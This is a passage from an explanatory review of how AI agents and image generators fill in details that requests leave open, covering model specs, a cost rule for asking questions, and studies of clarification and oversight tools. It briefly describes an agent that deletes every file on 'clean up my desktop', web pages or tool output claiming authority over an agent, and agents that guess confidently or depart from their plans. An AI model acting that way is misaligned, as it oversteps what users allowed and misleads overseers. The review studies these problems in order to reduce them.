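Their measure of arbitrariness for an annotator a is

DA(a) = Pr( a prefers the answer the principles oppose | the principles agree and a has a preference )

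Buyl and colleagues applied this to two public collections of safety comparisons, using 21 principles from an earlier project. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge which answer each principle favoured. The principles conflicted in only 15 to 20 percent of pairs. When the principles agreed, human annotators still chose the other answer 28.9 percent of the time in Anthropic's HH-RLHF collection. In PKU-SafeRLHF, they did so 14 to 20 percent of the time, depending on whether they were judging safety, helpfulness or overall quality.

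"Arbitrary" is a harsh word for these choices, because the annotators weren't working from those 21 principles. Anthropic had largely let them use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful. The 28.9 percent therefore combines careless choices, considered disagreement with the principles, and mistakes by GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored below 1 percent, which mostly reflects its consistency with its own judgments.

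More troubling, a language model can fail to learn how people weigh principles even when the reward model used to train it has captured this. Buyl and colleagues ranked principles by how often each prevailed in a conflict, both for human annotators and for models, and measured disagreement as the share of pairs ranked in opposite order. On HH-RLHF, the two reward models they trained disagreed with the human ranking on 14 and 21 percent of pairs. The two language models trained with those reward models disagreed on 44 and 71 percent, where a random ranking would average 50. Both language models were small and are now old.

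### What developers tell their models

Developers also guide discretion with written rules. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, ranks instructions by authority (OpenAI, 2025, version of 27 October 2025). Root rules come first, and nobody can override them in a conversation. Below them are OpenAI's system rules, then instructions from "developers" (the firms called operators here), then instructions from users, and finally guidelines, which even a hint from context can override. Web pages and tool outputs have no authority by default.

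This ranking limits who can widen a permission. For example, a web page that an agent opens can't authorise it to delete files. But a model may treat relevant tool output as having implicit authority when this fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects, an exception that OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe as a clarification from the same month. A coding agent might therefore follow a note in the project about how to run the tests. This is practical, but the agent must judge the user's intent before it knows whether it has permission.

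OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes defaults as the assistant's "best guess" about details that nobody specified. Some defaults are easier to override than others. A request to talk like a realistic pirate is enough to relax the guideline against swearing, but only an explicit instruction can override the default of objectivity, because OpenAI doesn't want a user's tone to change the model's commitment to facts.

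OpenAI writes these defaults down partly to make its models predictable. For example, a request for code leaves open whether the user wants an explanation or just a working program. A model could decide from general principles each time, but people would find its choice harder to predict. With a written default, OpenAI makes that choice instead of the model, and outsiders can see and criticise it.

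In September 2025, OpenAI added principles for agents that act in the world. An agent should stay within an agreed scope, "like a consultant operating under a Scope of Work", which covers its actions, its subgoals and what it spends. The agreement can be implicit, so the sign-in brief can authorise the agent to create a user table without mentioning one. The agent should also prefer approaches it can undo, keep irreversible actions to a minimum and disclose them.

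The OpenAI document illustrates the danger with an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". It tells the model to consider "which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and goals" and to ask questions where appropriate. For side effects, OpenAI gives the model considerations to balance against finishing quickly and rejects a single mechanical rule, deliberately leaving the model what Dworkin calls weak discretion.

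OpenAI updated the Spec again in December 2025 and on 18 August 2026. Its update notes mainly cover teenagers, false premises and the limits of what models can do, and mention no change to the principles on scope. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by thezvi, lists the rules in an earlier version, with stating assumptions and asking clarifying questions at the guideline level. A user who has made clear that they don't want questions could therefore override that rule without mentioning it.

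Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says Claude should read a request neither too literally nor too liberally, look for the aim behind it, and respect standards the requester might not think to mention, such as keeping to the programming language a project already uses. Claude should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. On long tasks, Anthropic wants Claude to avoid long waits, for example by making choices that are clear and reversible, but to take special care just before a destructive action.

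Both companies therefore favor proceeding when an action can be undone and pausing when it can't. Neither specifies how confident a model should be before it acts on a guess. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully follow the Spec, so the Spec is better evidence of what the company wants than of what its agents do.

### A rule for asking

A simple calculation can help with the decision. Let p be the probability that the agent's best guess is right, L the cost of redoing the work if it is wrong, and c the cost of a question. Proceeding costs the requester (1 − p) · L on average, while asking costs c. The agent should ask when

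(1 − p) · L > c

Suppose the agent is 70 percent sure which database the owner wants, changing it later would take 180 minutes, and a question takes 5 minutes of the owner's time. Guessing would lead to an average of 0.3 × 180, or 54, minutes of rework, so the agent should ask. Suppose instead that it is only 40 percent sure what colour the owner wants for a button, but changing the colour takes 2 minutes. Guessing would lead to an average of 0.6 × 2, or 1.2, minutes of rework, so the agent should proceed. Thirty such questions would take 150 minutes of the owner's time and save only 36 minutes of rework.

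The agent should therefore ask about the choice it is more confident about, because uncertainty matters only in proportion to the cost of a mistake. Rearranging the rule gives the confidence at which the agent can stop asking:

p ≥ 1 − c / L

The agent needs to be at least 97.2 percent sure to act on the database without asking. It never needs to ask about the button, because even a guess that is sure to be wrong is less trouble than a question.

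The comparison resembles the one for penalty defaults, except that an agent can decide case by case instead of applying one policy to everybody. It is also a simple case of a 1999 proposal by the computer scientist Eric Horvitz that a system should weigh the benefit of acting against the disruption of interrupting and the value of leaving the user in control. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (Bui and Evangelopoulos, 2026) builds on that proposal. In its version, an agent can notify the programmer, ask a question, draft some work or stay silent, and it picks the action with the highest expected usefulness after subtracting the disruption to that person at that moment.

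Five minutes may be too low an estimate of the time lost to a question. Bui and Evangelopoulos cite research in which programmers took 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an interruption while fixing a bug, and 30 to 60 minutes during work on architecture or security. If the owner is doing such work and c is 60, even the database question takes more time than the 54 minutes it would save. The agent could wait for a break and meanwhile work on something that doesn't depend on the answer.

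Grouping questions also changes the result. Suppose four of the five minutes per question come from the interruption and one from answering. Thirty button questions in a single message then take 34 minutes instead of 150, slightly less than the 36 minutes they save. Yet Bui and Evangelopoulos found no sign in the public documentation of five deployed coding agents that any of them calculates how much an interruption burdens the user.

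The rule also assumes that the requester knows the answer. If the requester's answer is right with probability a, the condition becomes

(a − p) · L > c

An owner who knows little about databases might choose the suitable one 72 percent of the time. Asking would then save 0.02 × 180, or 3.6 minutes, which is less time than the question takes. The agent would do better to ask something the owner knows, such as how many people will use the app or whether it will handle payments, and then choose the database itself.

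### Stating an assumption

An agent can also proceed and state what it has assumed: "I'm using PostgreSQL; tell me if you'd prefer something else." The requester can correct a bad guess without having to answer every question. If reading the statement costs s, the requester notices a wrong assumption in time with probability d, and correcting it then costs E, the expected cost is

s + (1 − p) · [ d · E + (1 − d) · L ]

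Suppose reading takes half a minute and the owner catches four out of five wrong assumptions. Correcting one early takes 20 minutes for the database and 1 minute for the button.

| Choice | Proceed silently | State an assumption | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database, 70% sure | 54 minutes | 16.1 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Database, 97% sure | 5.4 minutes | 2.1 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Button colour, 40% sure | 1.2 minutes | 1.2 minutes | 5 minutes |

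Stating an assumption works best when the guess is probably right but a mistake would waste a lot of time. The benefit depends heavily on the requester seeing the statement early. If the agent mentions the database only near the end of a long summary, the owner might catch a wrong choice one time in ten. At 70 percent confidence, the expected time lost then rises to 49.7 minutes, barely less than if the agent had said nothing.

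### When the harm falls on other people

So far, L has covered only the requester's time. Suppose the sign-in agent is deciding whether to make all 2,000 existing users reset their passwords. It is 95 percent sure the owner wants this, and if it is wrong, the owner will spend 20 minutes apologizing. The owner's expected loss is 1 minute, so an agent that counts only the owner's time should proceed. But if each unnecessary reset takes a user 3 minutes, the users together lose 6,000 minutes. The combined expected loss is then about 301 minutes, and the agent should ask.

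An agent deciding whether to ask should count other people's losses, but asking helps only if the person who answers has the authority to decide. An owner may decide whether to inconvenience users with a reset. If the agent asks whether it may store passwords in readable form, the answer can show what the owner wants, but a yes wouldn't make users any safer or mean that they had agreed. The agent should therefore store the passwords safely without asking.

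Some mistakes also can't be undone, so L can't sensibly be measured in minutes. If an agent deletes old accounts along with the only copies of customers' messages, no amount of work will recover the messages. An agent can often reduce the possible loss before deciding whether to ask. If it marks the accounts as inactive and keeps the data, reversing the decision might take 4 minutes, so the agent can proceed without asking. OpenAI's preference for reversible approaches reduces the possible loss in this way, even when the agent can't estimate p very well.

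### Agreement that hides a gap

The rule requires an estimate of p, and a system that doesn't notice an open detail in effect treats p as 1. One way to estimate p is to have a model write several programs from the same brief and compare how they behave. If they behave differently, the system asks the user.

Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, tested this method on versions of 378 short Python problems that other researchers had made ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. Three models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, each wrote ten programs per problem, which Richter and Papadakis ran on the same inputs. They measured inconsistency as the chance that two of a model's programs behave differently on a random input. Claude's inconsistency was 2.79 times as high on the underspecified tasks as on the originals.

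Many tasks gave no warning at all, which the average does not show. On the incomplete versions, which best match "underspecified" as used here, all ten programs behaved identically in 50 to 66 percent of tasks, depending on the model. In 32 percent of the incomplete tasks, GPT-4.1-mini's programs agreed with one another and were all wrong. One of the original problems asked for the largest value in a list of numbers and text. Claude's programs consistently returned the largest number, but the tests expected the largest whole number.

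Claude's reading in that example is reasonable, so "wrong" here partly means "different from what the test's writer had in mind". A reasonable reading can also differ from an owner's unstated wishes. An agent that sees ten identical programs would estimate p as close to 1 and never ask, even though the owner wanted something else.

Writing more programs helps, but it is expensive. Richter and Papadakis calculate that a model would have to write about 300 programs per task to establish with 95 percent confidence that any other behaviour has less than a 1 percent chance of appearing in the next program. For the 378 problems, that would cost about $391 with Claude, compared with $1.30 for one program each. Even then, the method would reveal only readings that the model can produce.

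Richter and Papadakis also let GPT-4.1-mini ask questions whenever its programs disagreed, with another language model playing a user who knew the right answer. On the incomplete tasks, correct solutions rose from 33 to 51 percent, still well below the 76 percent on the original descriptions. The share of tasks where the programs agreed on a wrong answer also rose, from 32 to 49 percent. The questions came from differences among the programs, so if every program misunderstands the main task and they differ only on how to treat an empty list, the model asks about the empty list. After the user answers, the programs agree but are still wrong.

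### Guesses that look like answers

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond when a question omits something essential. They gave five open-weight models 142 factual questions in two forms, one complete and one with the main reference removed. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

| Result | Complete question | Reference removed |
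|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 59.9% | 31.8% |
| Wrong answer | 38.5% | 34.5% |
| Asked for clarification or declined | 1.7% | 33.7% |

Much of the fall in correct answers comes from models asking for the missing information, which is usually what they should do. Wrong answers fell slightly as a share of all responses, but when models did answer, their error rate rose from 39.1 to 52.0 percent.

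A guess does less damage if the reader can recognise it. Only 5.7 percent of the answers to incomplete questions stated an assumption or mentioned that something was missing. Phrases such as "I think" or "might" appeared in 27.3 percent of wrong answers to these questions and 22.3 percent of wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. A reader therefore couldn't tell from the wording whether the model had enough information.

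The setup may have discouraged questions. The researchers told the models to answer "accurately and concisely" and used the lowest available reasoning settings. Some shortened questions were also still fairly easy to guess. The 33.7 percent is therefore a poor estimate of how often people see clarifying questions in everyday use. These conditions don't explain the lack of stated assumptions as well, since stating one would have taken only a short phrase.

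Scoring can also push models towards guessing. The raters in this study at first marked many requests for clarification as incorrect, and the researchers had to relabel 247 replies. Many tests have the same problem because they give one point for a correct answer and zero for everything else, including a question. Even a guess with a 1 percent chance of being correct then scores higher on average than asking. Sadi and colleagues therefore recommend scoring clarification as a separate outcome.

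### Research agents that answer a different question

A mistake matters more when an agent spends a long time acting on it. Deep research agents search the web and academic papers repeatedly before writing a long report with citations. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) began by comparing the first and final versions of 176 questions from three junior researchers to see what people leave out when they use these agents. The first versions often lacked a limit such as a period or place (45 percent), a precise technical term (37 percent) or a preference about the answer (33 percent).

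They then removed such information from questions in three existing tests and gave both versions to three agents, without telling them that anything was missing. This table gives the range across the three tests when the researchers removed all three kinds of information that a question contained.

| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | Showed no awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 13–18% | 8–33% | 55–74% |
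| DR Tulu | 0.2–1% | 13–51% | 48–87% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.5–2% | 6–18% | 80–93% |

GPT-5.4 asked the most, but mainly when the omissions were severe. When only one kind of information was missing, it asked in at most 9.5 percent of runs. On the largest test, removing everything cut the agents' average scores by 60 to 65 percent.

The reports gave readers little reason to suspect a problem. For the two agents that cite sources, the share of citations that supported their claims didn't change significantly. In one example, the full question concerned a drug for bleeding after a tonsil operation. When the question didn't mention the operation, DR Tulu wrote mainly about patients who cough up blood from the lungs. That is a reasonable answer to the shorter question, but the score against the full question fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

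In three of the four conditions, agents that stated an assumption lost more quality than those that showed no awareness of the gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice only the more serious gaps, where any guess is likely to fail, so this result doesn't mean that stating assumptions makes reports worse. The test also gave the requester no chance to respond before the agent finished (d = 0 in the formula for stated assumptions), so a stated assumption could warn the reader but couldn't improve the report.

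### Knowing when to stop asking

An agent that asks one good question may still lack something it needs. Huang and colleagues tested this with problems in which a model needs up to four missing values and can request one at a time. In one example, the model has to identify an animal that can swim, which could be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. If the animal has gills, it must be the shark. If it doesn't, the model also needs to know whether it lays eggs and whether it has feathers.

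Models usually recognised that something was missing but underestimated how much. In logic problems with two missing values, they guessed too few about four times as often as too many. They often stopped asking before they had enough information, and telling them how many values were missing helped them only slightly in identifying which ones. The models solved the logic problems when the researchers supplied all the necessary values, so weak reasoning doesn't explain their failures on those problems.

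The asking rule can cause the same mistake if an agent considers one question at a time. Suppose the best database depends on both the number of users and the kind of data, and neither answer helps much alone. Learning the number of users might raise p only from 70 to 71 percent, which saves 1.8 minutes and doesn't justify a five-minute question. Asking both questions takes 10 minutes and saves almost 54. An agent that values each question separately would ask neither, so it has to value them together.

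The order of questions matters too. Some of the medical problems that Huang and colleagues used follow diagnostic guidelines, where one finding determines which test is relevant next. Asking in the wrong order lowered accuracy even when the model eventually obtained every value it needed. In the sign-in brief, the agent should find out whether the app is for the public or for a company's staff before asking which company account system to connect.

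### Questions and interruptions in daily use

Laboratory tests set in advance how many details are missing, which nobody can do for real projects. Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (February 2026) instead studied how people use Claude Code. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. New users interrupted it in about 5 percent of turns and experienced users in about 9 percent, although experienced users also more often let it work without approving each action.

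These figures show that a deployed agent can ask fairly often and that it asks more when the work is harder, but not whether it asked about the right things. Experienced users may interrupt more because they recognise a bad choice sooner, or because they watch for trouble instead of approving every step, but in either case they can interrupt only over choices they notice.

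## Inspecting and steering the choices

A person has to find a choice before they can change it on purpose. Before generation, they can read the system's plan for filling in the missing details. During generation, researchers can read signals inside the network. Afterwards, anyone can examine the result. Each kind of inspection produces a report about the model's choices, and that report needs to match what the model does.

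| Point of inspection | What a person reads | Test of fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Before | A plan or a list of assumptions | Run the original request many times without the plan and compare the results with it |
| During | An answer based on the network's internal signals | Finish the picture and compare it with the answer |
| After | The result, with an account of where each part came from | Change the supposed source and see whether that part changes |

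A plan that predicts the image generator's choices poorly can still be useful for steering them. Suppose a planner gives the doctor in the hospital layout a 50 percent chance of being a woman, while the generator draws a man nine times in ten. A requester who trusts the plan and leaves the doctor's gender open would expect four male doctors in a row about one time in 16, but would get them about two times in three. If the system instead writes "a woman" into the prompt, the generator will usually draw one, because the plan's choice is now an instruction.

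### Belief graphs

An early prototype displayed such probabilities on screen. Hahn, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty*, built agents that turn a short prompt into a "belief graph". The graph's nodes are things that may appear in the picture, including some the prompt doesn't mention, and general features such as style and time of day. Each node has a probability, an importance score and a list of attributes with possible values. For a prompt about a homemade breakfast on a wooden table, the graph gave a fork a 35 percent chance of appearing and American cuisine a 9 percent chance. The user can edit the graph or answer the agent's questions, and the agent updates the prompt and the graph.

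Gemini 1.5, a language model, estimated these probabilities, but a different model, Imagen 3, drew the pictures. Hahn and colleagues say they designed the graph to match the detailed prompts the agent could write from its own beliefs, not what the image model would produce from the original prompt. So the 35 percent doesn't mean that 35 of 100 Imagen pictures would contain a fork. In the prototype, the agent merges the conversation into one prompt, and the image model still fills in whatever the conversation didn't cover.

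The graph can also misrepresent the request. One agent asked whether there was a cake in the picture even though the prompt had already mentioned one. Hahn and colleagues explain that the language model may assign a requested object a probability below 100 percent of being in the picture.

That agent picked its questions by multiplying each detail's importance by its entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

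score = importance × ( −Σ p log₂ p )

This rule tends to pass over strong defaults. If the graph gives the doctor a 90 percent chance of being a man, the entropy is 0.47 bits, and an importance of 0.9 yields a score of 0.42. Four equally likely wall colours have an entropy of 2 bits and score 0.6 even at an importance of 0.3, so the agent would ask about the walls first. A graph that matched the generator more accurately could make this worse.

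Hahn and colleagues tested three agents with a simulated user, a language model that answered up to 15 questions about a target picture. On 30 artistic scenes, pictures made from the short prompt alone scored 0.35 out of 1 for agreement with the full description of the target. The agent with the scoring rule reached 0.69, and the one that had a language model write questions using the graph reached 0.86. The agent that asked questions without using the graph scored highest, at 0.96, and also came first on almost every other measure. The agent that consulted the graph relied too heavily on the graph's importance scores, which were sometimes wrong.

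The comparison with the short prompt mainly confirms that more information produces a closer match. It provides little evidence about whether people benefit from seeing the graph, since the simulated user had no trouble answering questions. In a survey of 143 regular users of image generators, 88 percent thought a graph of objects and attributes could help them, including the 35 percent who chose the lukewarm answer "could help". The survey measured what people expected of the feature before they had used it.

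### Plans that people can edit

*RECOMPOSER* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer tool, from Apple and Tufts University, that replaces the probabilities with a plan in designers' terms. A planner reads the request, asks questions and lists the assumptions it would otherwise make. It then breaks the picture into elements such as subject, composition, lighting, palette and style. Each element has its own editor, so a user can drag objects around a layout or pick colours from a reference image.

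Every element also has one of four influence levels:

- None keeps the element on the screen but leaves it out of the final prompt.
- Guide offers it as a loose direction that the generator may reinterpret.
- Strong asks for close adherence, with small changes where the picture needs them to hold together.
- Locked asks the generator to preserve it as faithfully as possible.

In one example, the generator kept a locked composition in place while redrawing a subject set to Guide. Setting an element such as style to None leaves it to the generator's default. These levels reach the generator as part of a prompt, so "locked" is a firm request that can fail. A mask in DLSS 5, by contrast, directly limits where the effect applies.

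Li and colleagues asked eight people who make images for work to try both ReComposer and an ordinary chat interface on a task of their own, varying which tool came first. Six of the eight used ReComposer's planner to correct assumptions before generating a picture. One removed text, another asked for dark mode, and an account manager made sure that the people in a training picture matched the actual workforce. A visual designer saw that the plan assumed an isometric drawing, which shows objects at an angle without perspective, and realised that a flat one would be better.

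In one of two apparent cases of anchoring with the chat interface, a marketing manager wanted a clay style to match existing advertisements but forgot to put it in the prompt. The model returned an animated style, and the manager kept revising the picture without correcting the style, then was surprised when the researchers mentioned it. The first result had evidently displaced the manager's original preference, or at least distracted from it.

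The account manager's experience with the chat interface is harder to interpret. The prompt hadn't fully described the employee and customer, so the model chose their expressions, uniforms and apparent demographics. The manager then made few substantial changes, explaining, "I'm just reacting to what it's already created". The picture may have changed what the manager wanted, an effect called anchoring, or it may simply have been good enough. To measure anchoring, researchers would have to record people's wishes in advance, show some of them a plan and others a picture, and count how many of their original wishes they kept. The test should also check whether plans anchor people, since the assumptions listed in a plan are first suggestions too.

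Some people didn't want to make every decision. A machine learning engineer answered questions about the audience for a figure but gladly left the colours to the model, saying, "I'm not really good with colors". Others skipped questions that didn't interest them, and several later returned to the plan after seeing the result of an assumption.

The study shows that these things happen, but not how often. Li and colleagues recruited participants from within their own organisation, and everyone was using the tool for the first time. Even in a random sample, six out of eight would be compatible with a true rate from about 35 to 97 percent. Participants made 11.4 edits on average with ReComposer and 4.8 in the chat interface. Li and colleagues treat this as a sign of engagement and control, which fits the interviews, but a tool that needed more correction would also lead to more edits.

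ReComposer has the same gap between planner and generator as the belief graph. Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote the plans, and two other Gemini models made the images. The paper describes the planner as showing what the model would fill in by default, but neither the user study nor the automatic tests compared the listed assumptions with images generated from the original prompt. This hardly matters for assumptions the user accepts, because they are added to the prompt, but it does matter for details the planner fails to list, which the image model still fills in with its own defaults without telling the user.

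Adding a plan can also introduce unwanted details. The researchers ran the whole system without a person, accepting all its own suggestions, and compared the pictures with those made from the plain prompt. On 1,600 prompts that test whether pictures match descriptions, the scores were nearly identical. On 1,000 harder prompts, adding the plan lowered the average score from 60.2 to 56.9 out of 100. Many of the failures involved text. Placeholder words from the plan's preview images appeared in the finished pictures, sometimes in place of the words the prompt had requested. Among images judged on the accuracy of their text, the failure rate rose from 23 to 46 percent. A user who read the plan would probably have replaced the placeholders, but a user who approved it without reading it would get them in the finished picture.

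### Reading an unfinished picture

Reading the generator's own activations (the numbers its layers compute at each step) avoids the mismatch between planner and generator. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* introduces a "Diffusion-specific Activation Oracle", a language model that answers questions about a picture before the generator has finished it.

The researchers used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open image generator, to make 500,000 pictures in 28 steps each. They saved activations at steps 6, 13 and 21, and had another model write about 2.5 million questions and answers from the prompts and finished pictures. At this image size, the generator divides each picture into 1,024 patches. A small network compresses the activations for these patches into 64 vectors. The oracle receives these vectors followed by a question such as "What color is the capital letter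 A?" The oracle learns to give the answer that will be true of the finished picture.

The researchers tested on 1,000 new prompts and kept only questions about particular pictures. They had already removed questions whose answers another model could guess with high confidence. The table shows the share of answers at step 6 that were correct, according to a language model that hadn't written the training questions.

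| Information used to answer | Details the prompt left open | Details stated in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 35.9% | 12.2% |
| Activations from a different picture | 37.5% | 22.2% |
| The blurry picture at step 6, read by a vision model | 43.5% | 24.0% |
| Activations from the right picture | 66.6% | 55.3% |

After a fifth of the steps, the oracle's accuracy on open details is therefore about halfway between guessing and perfect. The comparison with shuffled activations rules out that the oracle had merely learned which answers are common, so the information must come from the particular picture. Giving the vision model the prompt as well as the blurry picture didn't close the gap.

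The oracle can read some open details sooner than others. At step 6, its accuracy on the arrangement of objects, their presence or absence, lighting and viewpoint was already close to its later level. Its accuracy on texture, clothing, hair, colour and the exact type of an object rose much more as the picture developed. In the hospital scene, the oracle might be able to read the height of the camera while the colour of the doctor's coat was still uncertain. This order agrees with GLIGEN, where boxes needed to act only in the first half of the process to fix the layout. But a low score at step 6 could mean either that the generator had not settled the detail yet or that the oracle was unable to read it.

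An accurate oracle could save a lot of computation. Suppose a requester wants a kind of doctor that the generator draws one time in ten, and the system keeps trying until it produces one. If the system completes every picture, it needs 280 steps on average. With a perfect oracle, it could abandon the wrong pictures at step 6 and would need only 82. If the oracle were right only two times in three, for both right and wrong pictures, the average would be 211 steps, not counting the computation needed to run the oracle. Wrong pictures are so much more common that only 18 percent of those the oracle approved would show the right doctor. For a detail this easy to describe, changing the prompt would take less computation.

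Using an oracle outside a laboratory presents other obstacles. Training one took about nine days on a data-centre chip, and its accuracy dropped when the researchers applied it to steps far from the one it had learned to read. They tested only one image generator. Users of a commercial service normally can't see activations, so the service would have to supply both the oracle and evidence that it works.

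### Steering through the oracle

If the oracle has learned something real about how the generator works, changing the activations until the oracle's answer changes should also change the picture. The researchers tested this by training a small add-on to the image generator. To get a pencil sketch, for example, they asked the oracle "What medium is the image made in?" and trained the add-on until the oracle favoured "Pencil" over "Photography". Unlike in the layer-targeted steering by Zaleska and colleagues, the researchers state the goal in ordinary questions and answers.

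The researchers compared it with two other ways of training an add-on. One used a vision model that read the blurry picture at step 6. The other, Concept Sliders, used pairs of phrases, such as "as a pencil sketch" and "as a photograph". A method can produce the desired feature by replacing the whole scene, so the researchers set three limits on how much the average picture could differ from the original. Another language model judged whether each picture had the desired feature.

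| Share of successful pictures | Tightest limit | Middle limit | Loosest limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Concept Sliders | 0.17 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Vision model | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.31 |

The oracle's advantage was clearest at the tightest limit, where it succeeded more than twice as often as either other method. At the loosest limit, it led Concept Sliders by about 14 of 256 pictures, and Concept Sliders did better on watercolour and sepia. The researchers chose each method's best strength using the same pictures they used for the final score, which may have inflated all three scores.

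All eight features in this test (artistic styles, sepia, a plain composition, evening light and rain) affect the whole picture, so the results don't show that the method could make the doctor older without changing the patient.

In another experiment, the researchers looked for the parts of the network responsible for a feature. They generated pairs of pictures from prompts that differed in one respect, such as a red or a blue door, and used the oracle to rank 1,375 components by their effect. When they copied the outputs of the top 32 components from the first generation into the second, the second picture took on the first one's feature 86 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for random components. This is good evidence that the oracle's answers depend on parts of the network that matter to the picture, although the prompts in this experiment specified the feature.

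### Checkpoints between a sketch and an object

People can also inspect a visual preview before the system makes the final product. In HandMade, users wear a virtual-reality headset and draw a rough sketch in the air, using a different colour for each part and describing the parts in words. The system renders the sketch from four sides, and an image generator turns these views into pictures of a finished object. Another model builds the textured 3D object only after the user has approved a set of pictures.

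The pictures act as a checkpoint where a user can describe a change in words, return to the sketch, or combine the front view from one attempt with the side view from another. Huang and colleagues point out that the generator must make choices the user never made to complete a rough drawing, and that the checkpoint lets the user decide which of those choices to keep. A three-level setting controls how closely the pictures follow the sketch.

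The first test measured whether the finished objects kept the drawn structure. Across 20 designs, 79 percent of the points in the sketch lay close to the surface of the finished object, compared with 65 percent when the system received only the text. The sketch therefore fixed positions and proportions that the text had left open.

In the main study, 18 people viewed a school chair with a writing tablet and a basket, then recreated it from memory twice, once by drawing in 3D and once by drawing flat views on a tablet computer. Drawing in 3D produced objects closer to the original for 15 of the 18 people, with an average error 8.3 percent lower. The drawing method also affected which details were left unspecified. One participant forgot the writing tablet's L shape in the flat version because they hadn't thought to draw the chair from above.

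Participants rated the checkpoint's help in deciding what to revise at 4.6 out of 5 with 3D drawing and 4.4 with flat drawing. In five sessions, they mixed revised views with earlier ones. But both versions had the checkpoint, so the study doesn't show how much it improved the chairs.

Users can approve a checkpoint and still get a result that differs from it, because the next stage can make new choices. In an earlier pilot with ten people, one participant liked the pictures but not the object built from them. The model that builds the object can smooth away thin parts, merge neighbouring ones or close holes, and it receives no text that might correct these changes. The four approved views also don't determine the parts of the object that lie between them or are hidden.

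Corrections were also sometimes hard to put into words. One participant wanted to remove a small piece of the chair's frame but found it difficult to identify in a sentence, so they went back into virtual reality to erase it. The film crew on "Dear Upstairs Neighbors" avoided this problem by painting corrections onto frames of the film and fine-tuning models on its artwork.

### From the picture back to the prompt

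Designers who let a language model expand a short brief can see the finished picture and the long prompt behind it, but can't easily tell which phrase to edit. In *GenTune*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) built a tool that lets a designer click on an object in the picture to see the related phrase. In a street scene, clicking on a car brings up "Vintage Cars". The designer can ask for a tram instead, and the tool either rewrites that phrase and regenerates the picture from the same seed, or repaints only the selected region.

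Twenty designers, 15 of them professionals, compared GenTune with a similar tool that lacked these links by revising a picture to follow four instructions from an imaginary client. They averaged 9.2 minutes and 5.3 attempts with GenTune, and 12.5 minutes and 6.8 attempts with the other tool. They also found it easier to match phrases to parts of the picture with GenTune and rated its results more highly. Three professionals then used GenTune on real projects for three days, and one reported finishing in two hours a job expected to take eight. There was no comparison to check that estimate against, but Wang and colleagues report that both studios kept using the tool.

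GenTune's method is less "traceable" than the paper's title suggests. It cuts out the selected object and uses CLIP, a model that scores how well images and words match, to find the most similar label from the prompt. A car gets the label "Vintage Cars" because it looks like a vintage car, whether or not that phrase caused it to appear. The matched phrase will often be the actual cause, since a generator usually draws what the prompt names.

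The method works worst for details that the prompt leaves open. If the generator adds an object that the prompt never mentions, no correct label exists, and the tool can only offer the nearest wrong one. Wang and colleagues list this among the causes of inaccurate labels. GenTune can therefore help a designer find details that the language model added to the prompt, but it can't properly identify those that the image generator added. It would be useful for the tool to report "no matching phrase" in these cases, so that the designer would know the object came from the image generator.

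Editing a phrase while keeping the seed tests what the phrase causes, which the label does not. Such edits show that one phrase can control more than one object. A designer tried to replace one blackboard with a painting, and every blackboard changed. Another added a traditional rope to a Japanese shrine, and the shrine's gate disappeared. A third replaced cars with a tram, and the generator also added overhead power lines, which the designer hadn't considered but liked. Repainting only a region prevents most such side effects, but the new part may not match the lighting or style around it. Designers chose to edit the prompt in 47 of 80 revisions and to repaint in the other 33.

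The side effects matter more once a client has approved a picture. One professional in the field study generated more than 20 images to add a giant robot to an approved scene, because changing the prompt altered too much of the layout. Another designer noted that clients often require everything else to stay exactly the same.

### Reviewing a coding agent's plan

Coding agents can present a plan before they change any files. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers about how they supervise such agents. The developers described setting limits before the first prompt, working out plans jointly with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the finished code. Earlier research had concentrated on the last two, which begin only after the agent has started making choices.

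An agent's plan for "add sign-in to my app" might list a user table, a password-hashing package and a login page. The owner can object to any of these while they are still easy to change. But the plan may not mention repeated failed sign-ins, and a list of planned work doesn't show what the agent has left out. One remedy is to make the agent fill in a fixed checklist, with entries such as "failed sign-ins: no limit". Somebody still has to write the checklist, but they can reuse it for every app.

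The model that writes such a plan often also writes the code, so there may be no mismatch between two models. The agent can still depart from its plan when it runs into problems. Comparing the plan with the changed files would reveal some departures, but that requires reading the code, which the developers said was difficult.

The developers coped by taking shortcuts, such as treating passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers aim for efficient oversight and accept that it won't be perfect. Relying on tests is sensible for the requirements they cover, but it is weak protection for open details, which tests often miss, as Mitsui found. An agent that overlooks the need to limit failed sign-ins is also unlikely to write a test for it.

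These interviews record what people say they do. Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and nearly all used agents several times a week. Dhanorkar and colleagues deliberately chose experienced users, expecting others to find supervision harder. A small app's owner who can't read code would have to rely even more on the plan and on whether the login page seems to work.

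### How much a person can check

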